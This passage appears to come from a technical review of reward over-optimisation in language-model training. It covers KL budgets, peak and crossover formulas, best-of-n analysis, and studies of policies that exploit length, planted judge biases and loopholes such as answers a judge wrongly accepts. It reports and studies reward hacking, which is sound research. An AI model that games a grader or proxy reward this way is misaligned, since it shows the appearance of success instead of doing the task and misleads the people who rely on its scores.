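The proof uses the covariance rule again. Imitating successes multiplies each response's probability by its chance of success divided by the average chance. If the proxy defines success, the true reward therefore changes by its covariance with the proxy, divided by the proxy's mean. If the true reward itself defines success, the change is its variance divided by its mean. The ratio of these two changes gives the formula.

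A proxy can do better than the true objective on this measure. If true reward averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is 0.2. Conditioning on it raises the average by only 0.02, because good and bad responses have similar chances of counting as successes. If a judge passes 10% of responses, its pass/fail score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a relative spread of 3, fifteen times as large. With a correlation of 0.5 between passing and true reward, conditioning on a pass raises average true reward by 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 times as much, or 0.15.

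The strict judge produces a larger gain because it moves the policy much further. Keeping the top 10% uses ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of KL, while conditioning on the true objective uses about 0.02. Russo measures movement by the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio and grows faster than KL when rare responses become common. For success conditioning, this divergence equals the square of the proxy's relative spread. The true gain is therefore the correlation between proxy and true reward, times the standard deviation of true reward, times the square root of the divergence. The quality-plus-bias model has the same form, with √(2K) in place of the square root of the divergence. In both, a bias reduces the gain from a given amount of movement only by lowering the correlation.

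Raising the pass mark can also change the correlation. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1, while one reliably gives about 0.9. Conditioning on a moderately high pass mark favours the reliable option and works better than conditioning on the reward itself. If the pass mark is too high, the reliable option seldom reaches it, while the erratic ones sometimes do. The correlation then turns negative and average reward falls.

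### No crossover and no peak

In the quality-plus-bias model with normal q and s, the correlation does not change as the KL budget K grows. Quadrupling K doubles the gains through both quality and style, so style's share is the same at 10 nats as at 0.1. Whichever of the two contributes more at the start therefore contributes more at every budget, both to the total gain in proxy reward and to the next small increase.

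Quality also doesn't peak. As long as it has a positive covariance with the proxy, it keeps rising in proportion to √K, and a bias only slows the rise. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, and Kwa and colleagues drew it for light-tailed, independent error. The gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so independent noise can't have been the only problem. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct objective gives worse results than not optimising at all.

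The assumption that the correlation stays fixed also fails in real training runs. Ye and Benton trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments, using a stronger Claude model as the expert whose judgment the proxy should match. They derive the covariance rule for a single training step, in which the expert's reward changes in proportion to the average product of the proxy's and expert's scores, each measured relative to its average for the prompt. Among proxies of a similar kind, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better results. But the correlation fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise.

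One of their proxies was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, not its written reasoning. Each time they retrained it on fresh responses, its correlation with the expert rose sharply, but the policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps. In some other runs, the expert's reward fell even while the correlation was positive. The rule doesn't allow for this, but it assumes that training changes each response's probability separately, whereas an update to a neural network affects many at once.

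The share formula therefore describes the next small step from a policy whose responses have just been measured. The model produces a crossover or a peak only with a further assumption that changes the covariances as K grows, such as a ceiling on quality.

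## Finding the KL budget at which more optimisation stops paying

The quality-plus-bias model gives a reason to stop optimising only if we also assume that quality has a ceiling or that style becomes harmful when pushed far enough.

A developer could stop at any of three budgets. Beyond the marginal crossover, further gains in proxy reward come more from style than from quality. At the cumulative crossover, style has contributed as much proxy reward in total as quality has. True reward is highest at the peak budget, which exists only if further optimisation makes answers worse. The two crossovers depend only on where the proxy reward comes from, so true reward may still be rising at both.

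### Quality that runs out

To illustrate a ceiling, suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer is worth 1 point. The judge also rewards a style unrelated to correctness. The style is normally distributed, and one standard deviation is worth 0.2 points (b·σs = 0.2).

As λ increases, each feature's contribution to the proxy reward grows at a rate equal to that feature's current variance, measured in points. This follows from the covariance rule. For style the variance stays at 0.2² = 0.04. For correctness it is a(1−a), where a is the share of correct answers, so it starts at 0.25 and falls toward zero as a approaches 1. The thresholds follow in four steps:

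1. The tilt turns even odds into odds of exp(λ), so a = exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)). The gain is a − 0.5 points through quality and 0.04λ points through style.
2. At the marginal crossover the two rates are equal, so a(1−a) = 0.04. This gives a = 0.958 and λ = 3.13.
3. The KL used on correctness is a·ln(2a) + (1−a)·ln[2(1−a)], or 0.52 nats. The KL used on style is 0.02λ², or 0.20 nats. The marginal crossover is therefore at 0.72 nats.
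4. At the cumulative crossover the two gains are equal. Correctness can add at most 0.5 points, and style reaches 0.5 points when λ = 12.5. The KL is then 0.69 nats for correctness plus 3.13 for style, or 3.8 nats.

| Tilt λ | K (nats) | Correct answers | Points through quality | Points through style | Style's share of the next bit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 14% |
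| 1 | 0.13 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 28% |
| 3.13 | 0.72 | 96% | 0.46 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.15 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 86% |
| 12.5 | 3.8 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | almost 100% |

Going from the marginal crossover to the cumulative one takes another 3.1 nats of KL. This extra optimisation corrects the last 4% of answers and moves the average style from 0.6 to 2.5 standard deviations above its starting point. True reward never falls in this example, so there is no KL budget at which it peaks.

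By the best-of-n formula, 0.72 nats lies between best-of-4 and best-of-5, and 3.8 nats is about best-of-120. Best-of-n differs from the tilt, so these figures need checking against what each extra sample adds. The fifth sample adds 0.031 points through correctness and 0.024 through style, while the sixth adds 0.016 and 0.022, so the marginal crossover matches the formula. Best-of-n gains less than the tilt for the same KL, and style's total contribution doesn't equal that of correctness until about 200 samples, later than the 120 given by the formula.

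The size of the judge's bias has little effect on the marginal crossover and a large effect on the cumulative one:

| Style's spread (points) | Marginal crossover (nats) | Cumulative crossover (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 13.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 2.0 |

Making every answer correct takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so quality can improve little beyond that point, whatever the bias. For style's total gain to overtake quality's, style has to add half a point by itself, and the KL this takes is inversely proportional to the square of style's spread. If that spread is 0.5 points or more, style leads from the start.

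The model's starting accuracy matters much more. Suppose it gets the question right 1% of the time, with the same style spread of 0.2 points. The variance of correctness is then only 0.0099, so most of the gain in reward comes from style at first. Correctness becomes the larger source at 0.07 nats, when about 4% of answers are right, and style becomes the larger source again at 5.4 nats. So a budget of 1 nat would be too large for the easier question and far too small for the harder one.

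### Style that does harm

A second constructed example gives true reward a peak. The proxy reward is still q + b·s, with q and s normal and uncorrelated, but true reward is now

q − (c/2)·s²

where s is the distance from the reference policy's average style and c sets how much that distance hurts. Small changes in style do little harm and large ones do a lot, as they would if answers of about the usual length were best.

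The tilt raises average quality by λσq² and average style by λbσs². It leaves the spread of s unchanged, so the average of s² rises by the square of the shift in style, λ²b²σs⁴. The gain in true reward is therefore

λσq² − (c/2)·λ²b²σs⁴

Since K = λ²V/2, we can replace λ with d·√(2/V), where d = √K:

gain = d(α − βd), with α = σq²·√(2/V) and β = c·b²σs⁴/V

The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), which is a peak budget of K = α²/(4β²). Its height there is α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at four times the peak budget. With σq = σs = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 2, we get V = 1.25, α = 1.26 and β = 0.4, so the peak is at 2.5 nats:

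| K (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 15 | 6.12 | −1.10 |

If the spread of style doubles to 2 and nothing else changes, the peak budget falls from 2.5 nats to 0.016, and the best attainable gain falls from 1 point to 0.06. The fall is steep because the peak budget is σq⁴V/(2c²b⁴σs⁸), which has the eighth power of σs in the denominator. The optimiser moves further along a style that varies more, and the harm grows with the square of that movement. A developer who set the budget on prompts with fairly uniform answers could far exceed the peak budget on prompts where the style varies twice as much.

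Neither crossover occurs in this example. Style's share of the proxy reward is 20% at every budget, or 50% after the doubling, so monitoring where the reward comes from would give no warning of the decline. The example with a ceiling on quality had both crossovers but no peak.

The peak formula applies to the tilt, and best-of-n does better here. The winners of best-of-n vary less in score than the tilted policy's responses, so they also vary less in style, which lowers the average squared penalty. In the original case, best-of-n peaks near n = 60, at about 3.1 nats, with a gain of 1.16 points. After the doubling, best-of-2 gains 0.40 points using 0.19 nats, while a tilt with the same KL loses 0.33 points. The peak budget therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as the judge.

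### Forecasting the curve from a sample

The form d(α − βd) doesn't depend on this particular kind of harm. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for small K the gain in true reward under the tilt is approximately

A·√K + B·K

for almost any proxy and any true reward. Let t be a response's true reward minus the average, and let z be its proxy score in standard deviations from the average. Then, with all averages taken over the reference policy's responses,

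A = √2 · E[t·z] and B = E[t·z²] − (2/3)·E[t·z]·E[z³]

A is the covariance of true reward with the standardised proxy, times √2. The first term of B is negative if responses with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. The second corrects for skewness in the proxy scores, since a given tilt uses more KL when they have a long upper tail. In the harmful-style example, A equals α, B equals −β, and the A and B terms together are exact at any K.

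The two terms can also completely fail to capture a limit on the gain. In the example with a ceiling, symmetry makes B zero, so the forecast is 0.66·√K. This gives a gain of 0.56 points at the marginal crossover, where the true gain is 0.46, and 1.28 points at the cumulative crossover, where the gain can't exceed 0.5.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how average human ratings would change if the other 70% were reweighted toward high proxy scores. On the summaries, at a K of 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 rating points. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 with A alone. They mostly reweighted all the items together rather than within prompts, and the main tests stopped at 0.10 nats, about half of what best-of-2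 uses. Further tests on the summaries went up to 0.20 nats, and the forecast with both terms again beat the one with A alone. The estimates of B were noisy, and 25% to 53% of them, depending on the dataset, had intervals that included zero.

A negative B from such a sample is a sign that the gain is starting to level off. One could put A and B into the peak formula, but Choi and colleagues warn against treating a negative B as a forecast of decline, and a peak at 2.5 nats would lie far outside the range they tested.

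### What decides whether best-of-n turns down

For best-of-n, the whole curve of true reward follows from one function. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose proxy score has rank u. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive what one more sample is worth:

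∫ u^n · (1−u) dQ(u)

An extra sample moves the winner past rank u only if all n earlier responses fell below u and the new one lands above it. The probability of this is u^n(1−u), which is largest near u = 1 − 1/n. At n = 64, half the winners come from about the top 1% of the reference policy's responses. A grader can therefore rank ordinary responses very well and still make best-of-64 worse than best-of-8 by misranking the best-scoring ones.

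Gui and colleagues prove that true reward can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, true reward has at most one peak too, and a developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point in n, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 between the median and the 99.9th percentile of proxy scores and again above the 99.9999th, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-10 then averages a true reward of 0.99, best-of-10,000 averages 0.01, and best-of-10,000,000 averages almost 1. Such a grader would be odd, but a developer who expects a single turning point is assuming that the grader doesn't behave this way.

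A proxy's errors do the most damage when they affect the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that when a proxy reverses the order of the best responses, results look acceptable at small KL, but the win rate collapses as KL grows. In the small exact model of *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy overrates a few rare, bad outputs. Increasing n in best-of-n first raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10.

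This was uncommon when Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses had below-average correctness in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same programming benchmark. One of the six showed a statistically clear rise and fall, with correctness peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, correctness was highest with no selection. Best-of-32 uses only 2.5 nats, so these tests can't rule out peaks at larger budgets.

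A peak can also arise when wrong answers vary more in style than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case where correct answers have normal scores with mean μc and spread σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and spread σw. The example with a ceiling on quality fits this description, with equal spreads of 0.2, and accuracy there never falls. But if correct answers score higher on average and wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls to zero, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. Yano and colleagues estimate the scale at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

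n* = exp[ (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ]

They caution that n* is not the best n and can be far from it. If the spread for wrong answers in the ceiling example rises from 0.2 to 0.5, n* is about 260, but accuracy peaks at 95% near best-of-10 and falls to about 84% by 260 samples.

### The peaks that Gao and colleagues measured

The best-known measurements of a peak are still those of Gao and colleagues (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning (PPO without a KL penalty). They set the reference policy's average score to zero and the gold model's variance to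 one.

With d = √K, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

- Best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning each have their own α and β. The best-of-n formula has the same form as the harmful-style example, so the gold score peaks at K = α²/(4β²), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of √K at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative α − β·ln d − β to zero gives d = √K = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score therefore peaks at K = exp(2α/β − 2), where it equals β·exp(α/β − 1).

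These formulas also show how much a developer loses by missing the peak. The answer doesn't depend on α or β:

| K as a multiple of the peak budget | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Misjudging the best KL budget by a factor of two in either direction loses less than a fifth of the gain, and stopping too early loses less than stopping too late. The reinforcement-learning column is less reliable at small K, because that formula has an infinite slope at zero and, as Gao and colleagues note, probably doesn't hold there. The finite-slope forms they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

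Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This test matters because the result of Choi and colleagues makes some such formula almost inevitable for small changes, but does not guarantee that two terms will still be enough at 10 nats.

However, a good fit doesn't identify the cause of the decline. An increasingly harmful style would produce this curve, but so would a grader that becomes less accurate as responses grow less like its training data. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation.

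With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and at a larger K. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, and only β fell as proxies grew. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given K, so it acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result depends on training settings.

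Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, although they had expected the larger one to peak much sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The experiment covered only these two sizes, though repeating it with a second proxy gave similar results.

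Newer evidence on policy size is less reassuring. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter AI judge choosing between pairs of fresh responses and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. These peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy may cover the same KL in fewer steps, so they don't contradict Gao and colleagues. But a step limit tuned on a small policy may be too high for a large one.

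### How training data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model of independent normal true rewards, the two limits on the gain combine into one:

gain ≤ σ·√( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

As before, σ is the spread of true reward, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a response is relevant to the prompt. The data term depends on how many relevant responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining responses, so their expected quality is only average. Even with a perfect ranking of the 2pM, the policy is choosing the best of 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows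 only with the square root of log(2pM).

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL budget K grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. This advice describes how the budget should grow but doesn't give its size. Developers have no easy way to measure p, and the best gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on ln(p√(2M)) instead of ln(1 + 2pM). The former is about half as large when p is 1, so the useful budget is uncertain by a factor of about two even within the model.

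Their experiment updates the design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n or the tilt at many strengths, and recorded the highest average gold score.

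That peak score grew very slowly with M. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern was the same for the tilt and the larger proxies. It also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's actual preference, although the fits were looser.

A line in ln M fits almost as well as one in √(ln M), at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. Paired tests favoured √(ln M) for the larger proxies with clean labels, but the two are hard to tell apart because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √(ln M) departs from a straight line in ln M by only about 4% of its total rise. The data clearly show slow growth but are weak evidence for the exact formula.

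Two features of the design also limit what a developer can learn from it about K. The fits describe the peak's height but not its location, so they support the advice on budgets only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

The bound levels off once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM) and never decreases. In the construction that nearly attains it, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's true reward equals its proxy reward on average, however hard it is optimised. This isn't guaranteed for trained reward models. More KL therefore can't help beyond ln(1 + 2pM), and optimising against an imperfect grader can start to do harm much earlier, as it did at 0.016 nats in the example with the doubled style spread.

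## Checking the predictions against training runs

The theory predicts that a policy will exploit features that the judge rewards and that already vary among the reference policy's answers, especially features that tend to accompany better answers. Experiments published since 2023 mostly support this, but they are much weaker evidence about how many nats of KL it takes to raise the reward. Of the five main studies in this section, only the one on direct preference optimisation relates its results to measured KL. Another reports n for best-of-n sampling, from which K can be approximated, and the other three relate their results only to training steps or to the weight of a KL penalty.

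### How much of the gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human preference labels, Stack has technical questions with labels based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with synthetic labels. Answers became longer on all three.

"A Long Way to Go" separates length from other improvements by sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bucket before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket, is the gain that would remain if length had not changed. The rest comes from responses getting longer.

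The covariance rule predicts this split. Let C be the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. If the two are jointly normal, the reward of responses of equal length has variance (1 − C²)V. The tilt raises their average reward by λ(1 − C²)V, out of a total gain of λV, so length's share of the gain should be C². Singhal and colleagues report C, which they measured on sets of eight responses per prompt, but they don't make this calculation.

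| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | C | Predicted share through length | Measured share | Measured share, triple KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.72 | 52% | 98% | 85% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.67 | 45% | 73% | 81% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.55 | 30% | 47% | 44% |

The formula ranks the three datasets correctly, though a random ordering would do so one time in six. On all three, training relied on length more than predicted. The 98% for WebGPT is uncertain because few of the buckets contained responses from both before and after training, but the figure was still 85% under the heavier penalty, which kept answers shorter. Training may have exceeded the predictions because PPO updates a single network for all prompts. A habit of writing more carries over from one prompt to the next, while the facts that make an answer right usually don't. The tilt treats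 each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for this carryover.

A baseline in Singhal and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much KL the extra length required. Choosing the longest of eight responses, which uses about 1.2 nats, raised average length on RLCD from 59 to 117 tokens. PPO reached only 94, so its increase in length needed less than 1.2 nats. On WebGPT, the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens. Reaching PPO's 230 would take about 5 nats if lengths are log-normal and about 10 if they are normal. Training therefore relied most on length on WebGPT, where longer answers required more KL. This is compatible with the theory, since the judge's weight on length matters as much as the spread of lengths, but it means that a low KL per extra word doesn't by itself predict exploitation.

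Changing the reward model is a more direct test. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the new reward model's C was −0.09, and training shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148. A reward model for harmlessness had a C of about −0.3, and training against it didn't lengthen answers either. The sign of C predicted the effect on length better than its size did. On RLCD, training against a reward model with a C of 0.43 produced answers of 112 tokens, while the standard reward model, with a C of 0.67, produced answers of 94 tokens.

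Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. A panel of OpenAI models simulating human raters compared the resulting answers with the reference policy's. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, almost the same as ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight answers from the reference policy won only 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT and RLCD, the reference policy's longer answers were therefore hardly better than its shorter ones, so training on length alone must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty on RLCD, the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

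### Win rates and the square root of KL

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured KL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL grew, the models' win rate typically rose and then fell. Runs with a light penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept increasing.

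They fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d(α − β·ln d) with d = √K. Its error was half that of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in √K, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The data therefore support √K as the right scale but don't distinguish between the two formulas. The fit is still informative because it used DPO rather than best-of-n or ordinary reinforcement learning, and win rates judged by GPT-4 rather than scores from a gold reward model.

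Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues, whose two policies peaked at almost the same KL. With the same penalty weights, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher K than the larger models and began declining almost immediately. The results may be compatible, because DPO has no separate reward model, so a larger policy is in effect also a larger grader, and Gao and colleagues found that peaks were later and higher with larger graders.

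To check how much length explained what each model had learned, Rafailov and colleagues also ran a regression on responses to new prompts. They regressed the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's on response length. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simpler features.

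The quality-plus-bias model with normal features doesn't predict this, because in that model style's share is the same at every budget. A ceiling on quality makes style's share rise with K, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. The closest match is the earlier example of a question the model gets right 1% of the time, where most of the first gain comes from style. Part of the pattern may also be an artefact of the measure. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length even in a model that has learned no preference for long answers.

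These models also exploited features other than length. Adding a length correction changed the curve of win rate against K, but the win rate still declined at high K.

### Biases that come with better answers

Wang and colleagues could observe exploitation more closely because they planted the biases themselves. They used two 27-billion-parameter Qwen judges. One gave the clean score, and the other checked only for the planted feature, which earned the bonus. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature both exceeded set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

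The finding that training exploits a bias toward a feature sooner when the feature accompanies good answers is based on an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. The ratio is the odds of the feature among successful responses divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Planted bias | Training prompts | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
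| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 116 | 1.09 |
| Rigid format | Instruction following | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each set of prompts, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier start. The covariance rule predicts this, because the reward gap between responses with and without a feature is the bonus plus the difference in their clean scores, and responses with self-praise started with lower clean scores. The rule also depends on the feature's starting rate, which the odds ratio leaves out, so the table is evidence about correlation with quality, not KL cost. Wang and colleagues report training steps throughout, not KL.

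The biases that training exploited last lowered scores the most. Among models trained on instruction following, the one without a planted bias scored 33.3 on a benchmark for that skill, the ones with word and format biases scored 27.3, and the one with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. On health questions, the unbiased model scored 47.4, the word and format models stayed above 43, and the self-praise model scored 36.1. The theory predicts this for features that correlate negatively with quality, since each increase in the feature also lowers quality.

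Once exploitation started, the feature's share rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the rigid-format run. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the rigid format only 66% of the time and the other three 95% to 100% of the time. They conclude that a model exploits a bias slowly if the behaviour is hard for it to produce. KL cost doesn't measure this difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how many updates a network needs to learn a behaviour. But only one of the four features was hard to produce, so something else about the format could explain the delay.

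The size of the bonus affected when exploitation started more than how fast it then spread. On health questions, with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for particular words, exploitation started at steps 133, 91 and 70. The share of high-scoring responses containing the words then took 29, 18 and 20 steps to rise from 20% to 60%. If the tilt strength had grown steadily during training, doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 would have halved this time. GRPO's rescaling of rewards probably explains why it didn't. With the rigid format, a larger bonus also moved the recorded start earlier, from step 316 to 262, but the format reached a 20% share at about step 170 in all three runs. The shift may come from how the start is defined, because a larger bonus pushes the average bonus over the threshold when fewer responses have the feature.

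In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) set the correlation between style and quality themselves. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't, mainly when the prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on the rankings. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 20% at best-of-1 to 60% at best-of-16, and from 19% to 100% under PPO.

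The reported results give n and keyword rates, not KL, but the best-of-n results are easy to convert to KL. The table uses a second version of the model, which behaved this way on all prompts.

| n | Answers with the keyword | Maximum if the grader always preferred the keyword | Nats needed for the change | Nats used by best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
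| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 0.66 | 1.84 |

Between 36% and 45% of the KL came from increased use of a keyword that nobody wanted. These figures are minimums because the keyword rates are pooled across prompts. Selection came close to the highest keyword rate it could have produced. PPO raised the rate from 19% to 100%, which requires at least 1.6 nats. With its KL penalty weight of 0.001 (λ = 1,000), the ideal policy would use the keyword almost everywhere that it added even 0.01 points to the reward.

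Selection can make a feature more common even when the reward model scores the feature itself negatively. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. The keyword still became more common as n grew, because it came with better answers. In the quality-plus-bias model, b was negative, but the covariance between the keyword and the score was positive. When they made the keyword answers only slightly better than the others, the keyword's rate rose from 11% to 33% at n = 16. When they made both kinds of answer equally good, the rate didn't rise.

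The reward model's bias also had an effect. Two clean models, in which the keyword had no link with quality, were trained with PPO against the biased reward model. At the checkpoints with the highest win rates, keyword use had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases were much smaller than in the models with the built-in link, but the clean models were also smaller and from different families.

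### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made their predictions before training began. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, using an AI judge to compare each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no maths, for example a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 patterns of this kind, they measured two quantities:

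- The propensity is the share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern, estimated from 4,000 samples.
- The false-positive rate is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

They call the product of the two the pattern's exposure. Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is 256 times the exposure.

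The model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers inserted them into its fine-tuning data. They made three starting models, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Of the 36 main runs, 33 used these models and three used a model without inserted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

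| Predictor | Correct first exploit, out of 12 runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the probability that a pattern the model exploited has a higher score than one it didn't. The figures come from 24 of the main runs, which used four of the seven judges.

The covariance rule gives a slightly different predictor. It says that a pattern's rate initially changes in proportion to p(f − m), where p is the pattern's propensity, f is its false-positive rate, and m is the share of all the starting model's responses that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues also tested this quantity, with GRPO's rescaling included. It too identified all 12 first exploits, and its AUROC was 0.993.

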